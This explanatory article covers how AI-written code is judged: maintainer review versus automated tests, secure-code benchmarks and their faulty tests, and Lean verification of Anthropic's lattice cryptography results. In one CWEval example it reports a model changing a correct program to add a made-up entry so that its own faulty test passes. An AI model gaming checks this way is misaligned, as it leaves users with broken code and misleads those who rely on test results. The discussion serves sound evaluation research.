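SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem, and succeeds if the patch passes automated tests. In a real project, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the software.

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, and the main analysis used only patches that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, and were not told who had written each patch.

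The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%.

On average, the pass rate on the automated tests was 24 percentage points higher than the corrected acceptance rate and 35 points higher than the uncorrected one. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23% before the correction and 33% after it.

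The correction depends on an assumption about how maintainers make mistakes. Let *g* be the true share of problems with a good patch, *r* the share of good patches that maintainers wrongly reject, and *f* the share of bad patches that they wrongly accept. Then

share accepted = *g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*f*

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right value of *g* if *r* is 0.32 and *f* is zero. If maintainers also accept some bad patches, the corrected score is too high and the real gap is larger than 24 points. The gap could also be smaller, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and a maintainer who guessed the source might have judged it more harshly.

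Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the automated tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests weren't meant to measure.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to current models.

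The choice of standard made a large difference even for that model. When automated tests judged its solutions, it could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes. When maintainers judged them, that time fell to about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long problems.

### An importer that handles normal files and can be attacked

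Security flaws are harder to notice than bad style because the program does everything its user asked for. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a feature that lets customers upload an archive, such as a ZIP file, and unpacks its documents into a folder called "imports".

Whoever makes an archive chooses the names of the files in it. The simplest program adds each file's name to the location of the "imports" folder and writes the file there. This works for "report.txt". But a name can also contain "../", which refers to the parent folder, so an attacker can make an archive that causes the program to write a file outside "imports", perhaps over the program's own settings. To prevent this, the program should work out each file's final location before writing it and refuse any file that would land outside the folder.

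A functional test uploads an ordinary archive and checks that the documents arrive. The safe and unsafe importers both pass. A security test uploads a crafted archive and checks whether any file has appeared outside the folder, and only the safe importer passes this test.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an importer like this to explain why functional tests miss such flaws. In one of its tasks, which involves a different flaw, several models had to rebuild a similar program, a service that imports configuration files from an archive. One of them, Kimi-K3, wrote 33 checks of its own, found that its code mishandled corrupt archives, and fixed the problem. Its program then passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

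However, Kimi-K3's code read the files with the parser's default setting, which lets the contents of a file create objects inside the running program. All four hidden attacks succeeded. Kimi-K3 had tested its code on damaged files but not on malicious ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe setting and passed both sets of tests, although the task description did not specify a setting.

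Sion and April found a similar weakness when AI models tested their own software. A model that overlooks an attack when writing the code is likely to overlook it when writing the tests.

### Testing the security tests

Wu and colleagues, mainly at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore, built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can exploit. They took 115 from public records and 35 from the private code of companies where the team's security experts had worked.

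For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code and asked a model to write it again from a description. This produced 450 tasks in three sizes. The smallest tasks leave gaps in existing functions, the middle ones remove whole files, and the largest usually remove up to 8,000 lines. The descriptions cover what the code should do but never mention security. The model sees neither the functional tests nor the security tests, which replay an attack against the running program.

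The results are reliable only if these tests are. The team took most of its vulnerabilities from an existing collection that came with tests, but many of those tests searched the source code for particular words, so a vulnerable program could pass if someone added the right comment. The team therefore wrote new tests that observe what the program does, and tried them on programs whose flaws it already knew. For the archive importer, the tests would have to give the following results.

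| Program | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original importer with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Importer with the official fix | Pass | Pass |
| Flawed importer with the fix pasted in as comments | Not part of this check | Fail |
| No importer at all | Fail | Fail |

The first two rows show that the tests can distinguish code with this flaw from the fixed version. Comments don't change what a program does, so the third row catches tests that inspect the code's text instead of running attacks against it.

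The fourth row covers a less obvious mistake. A poorly designed security test would pass a program that doesn't start, because such a program can't be attacked. In eight tasks, the security tests passed even with the code missing, mostly because the service couldn't start without it. Wu and colleagues removed those tasks and the others built from the same vulnerabilities.

These checks run each security test on one vulnerable program and one fixed program. Two programs are enough to expose a test that doesn't work at all, but far too few to measure its sensitivity or specificity. For example, a test might accept the official fix but reject a different fix that is just as secure.

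In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in the tests for SusVibes, a benchmark based on past vulnerabilities in Python projects. The vulnerable code had already failed these tests, and the fixed code had passed. Five software engineers then read the tests and judged that 6.5% depended on details of the original fix unrelated to security. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. The engineers rewrote the faulty tests, and the benchmark kept 186 of its 200 tasks. Without this review, about half of the tests would have carried some risk of rejecting secure code.

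Vulnerable code can also pass security tests. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, each task has an average of about seven security tests, all aimed at one known vulnerability. A program that passes them resists those attacks but may have another, untested flaw. A mathematical proof is a stronger check because it can cover every possible input.

### Most of the working code kept the flaw

Wu and colleagues gave the 450 tasks to six models in October 2026. The models' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed both the functional and security tests most often, on 25.1% of tasks, and Kimi-K3 least often, on 16.4%. Most of the code that worked was still vulnerable, and anyone who didn't check its security would have accepted it.

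Success at one size was weak evidence of success at another. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

The models did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where 34% of attempts passed both sets of tests. A careful programmer prevents these errors by adding a check next to the line that needs it. The models almost never succeeded when the protection depended on a policy. 2.4% of attempts passed when the program had to refuse to fetch certain addresses or files, and 0.7% passed when it had to withhold sensitive information.

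In one of the information tasks, the missing code defined two settings, one of them a password. The program prints its settings in reports that users often publish. All six models made the password printable because the surrounding code did the same with every other setting. The official fix changed two short labels so that the program could still read the password but would never print it.

Using several models would help with some tasks. At least one of the six wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. But the hidden tests identified the successful attempts, and an ordinary user would need another way to choose among the working programs. No model succeeded on the other 252 tasks, so comparing the models' programs may not reveal the flaw. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with human programmers.

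### Why other benchmarks report far more secure code

Some studies published at about the same time report much higher scores. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, a set of 119 small programming tasks. With a plain request that didn't mention security, 81.2% of its programs worked and were secure. The researchers then gave the model descriptions of relevant weaknesses, had it write tests before the code, and let it repair the code when those tests failed. This raised the score to 92.1% on CWEval's own tests.

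In BaxBench, models write small web applications, which are then attacked. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the benchmark's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 with three prompts. The model scored 56% when the prompt didn't mention security, 66% when it included a general reminder to follow good security practice, and 69% when it named the weaknesses to be tested.

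Results were at the lower end in *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to write short programs from written descriptions alone. None of the ten directly prompted models reached 15% in any of three programming languages.

The table shows selected results, with percentages rounded. The last column gives the share of working programs that are also secure, which partly separates security from general programming ability.

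| Benchmark | Model | Security in the prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | General reminder | 57% | 12% | 21% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | None | 91% | 25% | 28% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | None | 89% | 25% | 28% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | General reminder | 88% | 46% | 53% |
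| DualGauge (Python) | GPT-5 | None | 39% | 15% | 38% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 86% | 56% | 65% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | General reminder | 85% | 66% | 78% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tested weaknesses named | 81% | 69% | 85% |
| CWEval | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | 85% | 81% | 96% |
| CWEval | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Relevant weaknesses, plus tests and repairs | 93% | 92% | 99% |

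The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and SusVibes use only features in which programmers had once left a vulnerability. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. CWEval's tasks need about ten lines of code on average, and some come close to stating the security requirement. One asks for a function that redirects users within a given domain, so a program that lets an attacker redirect them to another domain also fails to do what the user asked.

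The 25% score therefore does not estimate how much AI-written code is secure. As an invented example, suppose that one coding request in 20 offers a chance to make a mistake like those in the benchmark, and that a model makes the mistake in 72% of those cases. Then 3.6% of its answers would contain such a flaw. Even at that lower rate, a product built from 100 requests would have three or four of these flaws on average, and an attacker may need only one.

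The amount of code doesn't by itself explain the low scores. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 20% of the smallest tasks and 31% of the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model reproduces the original flawed design when it fills a gap in existing code, but is free to choose a better one in a larger task.

The effect of the prompt is clearer, because the team reran four models on the same 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The scores of GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max rose by 16 to 22 points, with little change in how often their code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. But the lack of a security reminder can't explain the low SusVibes scores, because Zhao and colleagues included one in all their main runs. The models they tested were older, which may partly explain the scores.

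Scores also depend on how many security tests a program has to pass. BaxBench has one to four per application, while DualGauge has about six per task, and failing one means failing the task. When Farinha ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 DualGauge tasks, its code passed 77% of the individual security tests but passed every security test on only 44% of the tasks.

The table can't show how much each cause contributes, because the models differ as well as the benchmarks. A better test would run one model on all five benchmarks, with the same reminder each time.

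### Tests that reject good code

Functional tests can also be wrong, and faulty tests are especially likely to reject security-conscious code. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements for each of 28 BaxBench tasks. Among the programs that worked, the share that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number that worked fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18.

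The model lost six tasks that it had passed without the requirements. Two of the new programs had ordinary bugs. The other four were stricter than the tests expected:

- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".
- One refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.
- One rejected a request that contained an undeclared extra field.
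- One rejected a request that didn't state what type of content it contained.

A program that refuses the test's password may then get no security result either, because the simulated attacker can't log in.

Farinha later replaced some test values with ones that followed published standards and retested programs from another run. In one web framework, 20 programs worked and were secure with the requirements, compared with 17 without them. In a second framework, the number was 19 both with and without them. This is weak evidence that the requirements help, since Farinha wrote the requirements manual, chose the new values after seeing the results, and had only 28 tasks per framework. But the password example shows, without any statistics, that the test penalises a sensible rule.

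However, stricter code can reject valid input. In a CWEval task, a small model had to write code to store a user's preferred languages. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave the model security advice, its code blocked the attack but also rejected valid lists of more than one language. The functional test correctly failed that program. To tell when stricter code is wrong, someone has to decide whether a real user would send the input it rejects.

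Mistakes in tests can affect a large share of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews SWE-Bench Pro, which measures whether models can add features to existing software. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

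It sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- The tests demand a particular implementation that the task never specified.
- The tests enforce a requirement that the task leaves out and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The task description points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

These faults both raise and lower scores. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would get only 70% from those, so to reach 80.3% it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that are too easy. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the published solution. Passing a broken task is therefore weak evidence that the code is good.

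The audit may also have missed faults, since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, just as the insurer's investigators saw only flagged claims. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. This suggests that the automated part of the process was better at detecting tests that failed good code than tests that passed bad code.

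A wrong test does more harm when a model uses it to revise its code. In another CWEval task, a program had to list the contents of a folder, and the first version was correct. But the model had written a test that required the folder's own name to appear in the list. To pass the test, the model changed the program to add a made-up entry with that name. Al Mamun and Uddin found that 71 of the 291 repairs their system kept had turned a faulty program into a working, secure one, but 11 had broken a correct program. They could count those 11 only because their system did not use CWEval's tests to make the repairs.

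### When a model in the ranking helps to write the tests

Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, and it helped build the benchmark. It wrote the task descriptions, checked them for hints about the fix, and helped write tests for the public vulnerabilities. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes the model.

Qwen3.8-Max came third, with 22.0%. Wu and colleagues say that this middling result gives no sign of an advantage. But the ranking can't show whether the model had one, because nobody knows how it would have ranked with another model's descriptions. A score just over four points lower would have put it fifth. It could have benefited from descriptions that suited how it interprets tasks, or from tests that covered the attacks it was most likely to identify.

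The team limited these risks. If a test fails on vulnerable code and passes on fixed code, it works, whoever wrote it. Five human experts also reviewed every test suite and every clause of the descriptions. These checks protect against faulty tasks, but they don't show that the tasks are equally hard for every model.

The low scores overall are more trustworthy than the ranking. Alibaba may have wanted Qwen3.8-Max to rank well, but it had no obvious interest in showing that its own model leaves most vulnerabilities in place. To check the ranking, another group could have a different model write the descriptions for a random half of the tasks and see whether Qwen3.8-Max does worse on that half.

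### Judging code by a requirement nobody stated

The models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* failed security tests for requirements that nobody had given them. Farinha argues that a model may fail such a test either because it can't write the secure version or because it didn't infer that the secure version was required. In the second case, "the generator was not given the requirements" describes the result better than "the model writes insecure code". OpenAI counts hidden requirements as a fault in a benchmark if a programmer couldn't reasonably infer them.

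Patir and colleagues defend testing for unstated requirements, provided each test specifies an attack and an outcome that no user would accept. The program may prevent that outcome by any method. The test of the archive importer easily meets this standard, because nobody who asks for an import feature wants strangers to overwrite files elsewhere on the server, and users shouldn't have to say so. A test for a minimum password length doesn't meet it, because reasonable products set different limits.

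Some tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* are harder to classify. One task is to write a function that fetches a file from a given address. The official fix allows only files inside one folder, but the task description doesn't mention this limit, and none of the six models added it. Wu and colleagues call the limit a deployment policy that isn't visible from inside the function. An experienced programmer might have asked which files users were allowed to read, but the models couldn't ask because the experiment ran without human contact.

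A comparison with human programmers would help show which requirements are reasonable. METR could correct its results because maintainers had also judged human patches. Researchers could similarly give experienced programmers the benchmark's descriptions with no warning about security. If most of them protected the importer but not the file-fetching function, the first test would be fair and the second would need a clearer description. The original code can't serve as the comparison, because the benchmark includes only cases in which that code was flawed.

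Whether the test is fair also depends on what the score is for. If a company is deciding whether to release code that nobody has reviewed, the test should include the unstated requirement, because an attacker can exploit the flaw regardless of what the description said. For a researcher who wants to know whether a model can write secure code, the scores with a reminder are better evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 25% without the reminder and 46% with it, which suggests that many of its failures came from not treating security as part of the task.

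More than half of its attempts still failed with the reminder, and a general request for security doesn't specify which files or data to protect. A more specific prompt can separate the two explanations further, but the evidence so far is mixed. Claude 4 Sonnet often failed even when Zhao and colleagues told it exactly which type of weakness each SusVibes task involved. Its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Repeating the experiment on the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* would show whether newer models have the same difficulty.

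## AI-found results about encryption, checked by machine and by a panel

Unlike a set of security tests, a mathematical proof can cover every case, and a computer can check it without knowing who or what wrote it. Checking one output this way, without relying on trust in its source, is called verification.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical reasoning. Lean could establish that the proofs were valid, but not whether anyone's encrypted messages were at risk, which a panel of cryptographers assessed separately.

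### What lattice cryptography protects

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must first agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. RSA, one of the older methods of protecting this exchange, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* explains that a large quantum computer could do this quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built.

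In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two lattice-based standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who issued a message or piece of software. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported for The Record that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare.

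Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers (3, 5). Its owner publishes sums made from the secret, such as 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, but adds a small random error to each, so 41 might become 42. Anyone could find the secret from the exact sums with school algebra, but when there are hundreds of unknowns, the algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. Geometrically, the exact sums give a point on a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions, called a lattice. An attacker has to find that point from the published sums, which give only a spot near it.

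In an unstructured lattice, the owner picks every multiplier (the 2 and the 7 above) separately. In a structured lattice, one row of multipliers determines a whole block of rows, each a shifted copy of the one before with some signs changed. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. The size of a block is called the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks in the secret is the rank, *k*. ML-KEM uses *n* = 256, with a rank of 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level.

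### The four results

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³, while in exponential time it grows like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial growth is in between, because the power rises with *n*, but only as fast as the logarithm of *n*.

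The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, gives the running time in a footnote to its assessment. Leaving out smaller factors, it amounts to

log₂(number of steps) ≈ *P* × (log₂ *n*)²

where *P* grows as a polynomial in the rank *k*. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, log₂ *n* rises from 8 to 9, so the right-hand side rises from 64*P* to 81*P*, an increase of about a quarter. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same change would double the logarithm.

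*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who says this scales much better with *n* than anyone previously knew or expected. But the computation required also rises exponentially with a polynomial in *k*. Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether researchers can improve the scaling with *k*.

The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that they strengthen the theoretical foundation for systems built on unstructured lattices. Such support is usually a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve some well-studied problem. A reduction shows that breaking the encryption is not easier than solving that problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

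Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Lean can't check this claim, because an unsuccessful search produces no proof. The claim's value as evidence depends on how hard Anthropic searched. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

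### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers use types to label data, so that a function that takes a date will not accept a name. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term of that type.

Suppose a term called `h` proves that, for every whole number *x*, if *x* is even then *x*² is even. Lean treats `h` as a function with two inputs, a number and a proof that the number is even. If `e` proves that 6 is even, then `h 6 e` proves that 6² is even. Lean rejects `h 7 e` because the types don't match: `e` is a proof about 6.

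A long proof is a very large term built from steps like this. People and AI models usually write commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble the term. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step in the finished term follows the rules and that the whole term has the type of the theorem. The tactics and the AI model can be opaque and full of errors, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce.

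Without a machine check, cryptographers rely on readers to notice mistakes. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that seemed to threaten some lattice-based encryption. Eight days later, two readers independently found an error in one step that Chen could not repair. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected a formal version of that proof.

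### What remains to be trusted

The kernel is a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Other programmers have written separate kernels for Lean, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, with the usual weakness that two programs can share a mistake. Some tactics also require trusting more than the kernel. For example, `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler to do a calculation. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, withholds its higher grades from proofs that use this tactic.

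Users also have to trust the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics needs only three:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- Objects that a chosen relation links can be treated as equal, under certain rules.

Anyone can add another axiom, including the theorem they want to prove. The placeholder `sorry` similarly stands in for a proof that someone still has to write. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can find such additions in seconds.

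That command doesn't flag assumptions written into the theorem itself. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper whose proofs AI agents found and wrote in Lean, takes some earlier published results as hypotheses, so the kernel confirms only that the conclusion follows if those results are true. This is legitimate, and the paper discloses it, but a reader who saw only the label "Lean-verified" could miss it.

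The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement matches the claim that people think the computer has proved.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. 2 − 3 has no answer among the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and division by zero has no answer in ordinary arithmetic, so Lean defines both as 0. This causes no contradictions, because the theorems about subtraction and division include conditions where needed, but it can change what a statement means.

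Suppose an engineer wants to show that an attack would cost exactly the attacker's budget, and writes this as "budget − cost = 0", using natural numbers. The budget is 2 and the cost is 3, so the attacker can't afford the attack. Lean nevertheless accepts this proof:

`example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and `rfl` has Lean compute both sides and confirm that they are the same. The proof is valid, but the statement is mistaken because it holds whenever the cost equals or exceeds the budget. If the engineer had used integers, which include negative numbers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and Lean would reject the proof. Writing "cost = budget" would also be safer, since it is false here with either kind of number.

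A useless algorithm can satisfy a formal theorem because the proof assistant Lean defines 0/0 as 0. Suppose a paper claims that an algorithm's average error is below 1% in the runs where it succeeds. The formal version divides the total error in successful runs by the number of successful runs. If the algorithm never succeeds, Lean computes this average as 0/0 = 0, which is below 1%, so the theorem holds. The formal statement also needs a condition on how often the algorithm succeeds.

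Mickus and Petkevičius give an example that relies on Lean defining the square root of a negative number as 0. The inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 holds for any *a* and *b* that aren't negative. If someone changes the condition to *a* + *b* ≥ 0, Lean can still prove the inequality, but for *a* = 10 and *b* = −1 the theorem states only that 0 ≤ 4.5. A theorem can also differ from the original claim without relying on this definition. If an AI agent requires *a* and *b* to be at least 1, its proof can pass the kernel but leave the claim unproved for smaller numbers.

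Statements about algorithms have a further difficulty, because a function in Lean doesn't have to be something a computer can run. "There is a function that turns every public key into a matching secret key" is easy to prove without knowing any cryptography, since the function can be defined as whatever the right answer is. Security depends on how many operations it takes to compute that answer, so a useful formal statement must define what a quantum computer can do and count its operations. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one user thought that Lean wasn't yet equipped for quantum algorithms, and another suggested that the running time of an algorithm's non-quantum parts might be the hardest thing to formalise. If a definition failed to count one kind of operation, a valid proof could make a slow attack look fast.

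Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models have compared its formal statements with the four papers. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo objects in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness doesn't make the Lean statements equivalent to every published claim. He links to a document on "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Disclosing departures is good practice and doesn't imply an error, but someone still has to judge whether each one matters.

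### Checking what a formal statement means

The most direct method is for a mathematician to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements for this reason, even though AI can now write the proofs. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to audit the intermediate results, which make up most of the material, because a strange or trivial one can't make the final theorem false.

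A program called a comparator can check that the new theorem matches a trusted formal version of the claim, if one already exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how a comparator matched the company's version of the theorem to a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. New results about lattices are harder to check this way because nobody had a reason to write a trusted version before the results existed.

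Researchers can test a new definition by trying to prove simple facts about it. For example, if they can prove that an algorithm that does nothing satisfies the definition of a successful attack, the definition is wrong. Wu and colleagues used the same idea when they ran their security tests on a program with its code missing.

Authors can also make comparison easier for others. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* displays each source statement next to its Lean version, with a warning that humans still need to verify the match. For the paper on arithmetic progressions, the author personally checked the main Lean definitions and statements and published a list of differences from the text, such as explicit constants where the paper gives only rates of growth.

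AI models can compare the statements too, but they make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which tested how well models judge whether Lean code formalises a paper's claims. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a claim had been formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time (a precision of 82%), because the Lean statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake (a precision of 100%), but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that had been formalised (its sensitivity). The models Anthropic used may have different error rates, but these results are a reason to have a person read the statements too.

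Mickus and Petkevičius also audited a public project to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The project's website marked 88% of its 289 entries as proved, including the main theorems of five of its ten parts. Only three of those five theorems established the full claim, and the other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 theorems that passed the kernel but brought the unsolved target no closer, so counting proved theorems would have been misleading in both cases.

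*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) is more sceptical of machine-made proofs. It argues that AI companies can automate the writing of formal text but not the social process by which mathematicians give results meaning. The examples above support part of this argument, since no kernel can check a statement's purpose. But because a kernel can check the proof, people no longer have to find every error in a long one and can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. The essay does accept that Lean verification provides one kind of rational evidence.

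### Whether the encryption standards are at risk

Even a perfect formal statement of the main theorem would not show whether the attack threatens ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The theorem describes how the attack's resource requirements grow as *n* increases, but both schemes use a fixed *n* of 256, so the threat depends on the actual requirements at that size.

On 16 November, two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared its results with several members of CIRG, a panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards, a scale that CIRG calls "galactic".

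An attack can be a theoretical advance and still be worse in practice. For example, if an older attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps and the new one follows the formula above with *P* = 16, then when *n* is 256 the older attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Degree *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
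| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |

The new attack needs fewer operations than the other only at the largest size in the table, where neither is feasible. The table's numbers are invented, and the real attack needs much more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. By the same formula, researchers would have to cut *P* from more than 16 to about 2 to bring the attack at *n* = 256 down to 2¹²⁸ operations, which would still be too many to carry out.

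CIRG's estimate is less certain than the theorem, because the panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would take, and no kernel checked the answer. But even if the panel had overestimated the computation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the attack would still be impossible to carry out.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says a key question is whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. No one can answer this by proving that all efficient attacks are impossible, because such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Confidence in encryption therefore rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and on the failure of many skilled people, and now AI models, to solve them. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond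 Not if but When* that weakening one of these assumptions doesn't necessarily break a standard built on it.

In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. NIST has an interest in defending its own standards, but CIRG had already reached a similar conclusion about the present danger. Anthropic also saw no practical threat, although it said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. These positions are compatible because an attack can be harmless today and still reveal a weakness that someone may exploit later.

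### Advice on changing encryption

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography despite the newly found attack on the new standards' foundations, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than that attack needs. NIST went further and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

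CIRG also advises organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support. ML-KEM's higher levels increase the rank *k* and keep *n* at 256, which makes the new attack harder because the computation it needs grows faster with *k* than with *n*.

Another recommendation is to use hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Martin reports that websites typically pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm. This protects users if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but the older algorithm would offer little help against a large quantum computer. Protecting users from a quantum attack on ML-KEM requires a second post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics. CIRG therefore urges NIST and other bodies to standardise more such schemes, even if they are less efficient, and advises engineers to build systems that let them replace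 a scheme quickly.

Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits before NIST's statement, told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. In his view, rushing to change keys or algorithms carries a greater risk of exposing data than the new attack does. This doesn't conflict with CIRG's advice to organisations that still depend on older encryption.

### The unpublished discoveries

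Two days after Anthropic published its papers, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had disclosed other findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They added that these findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

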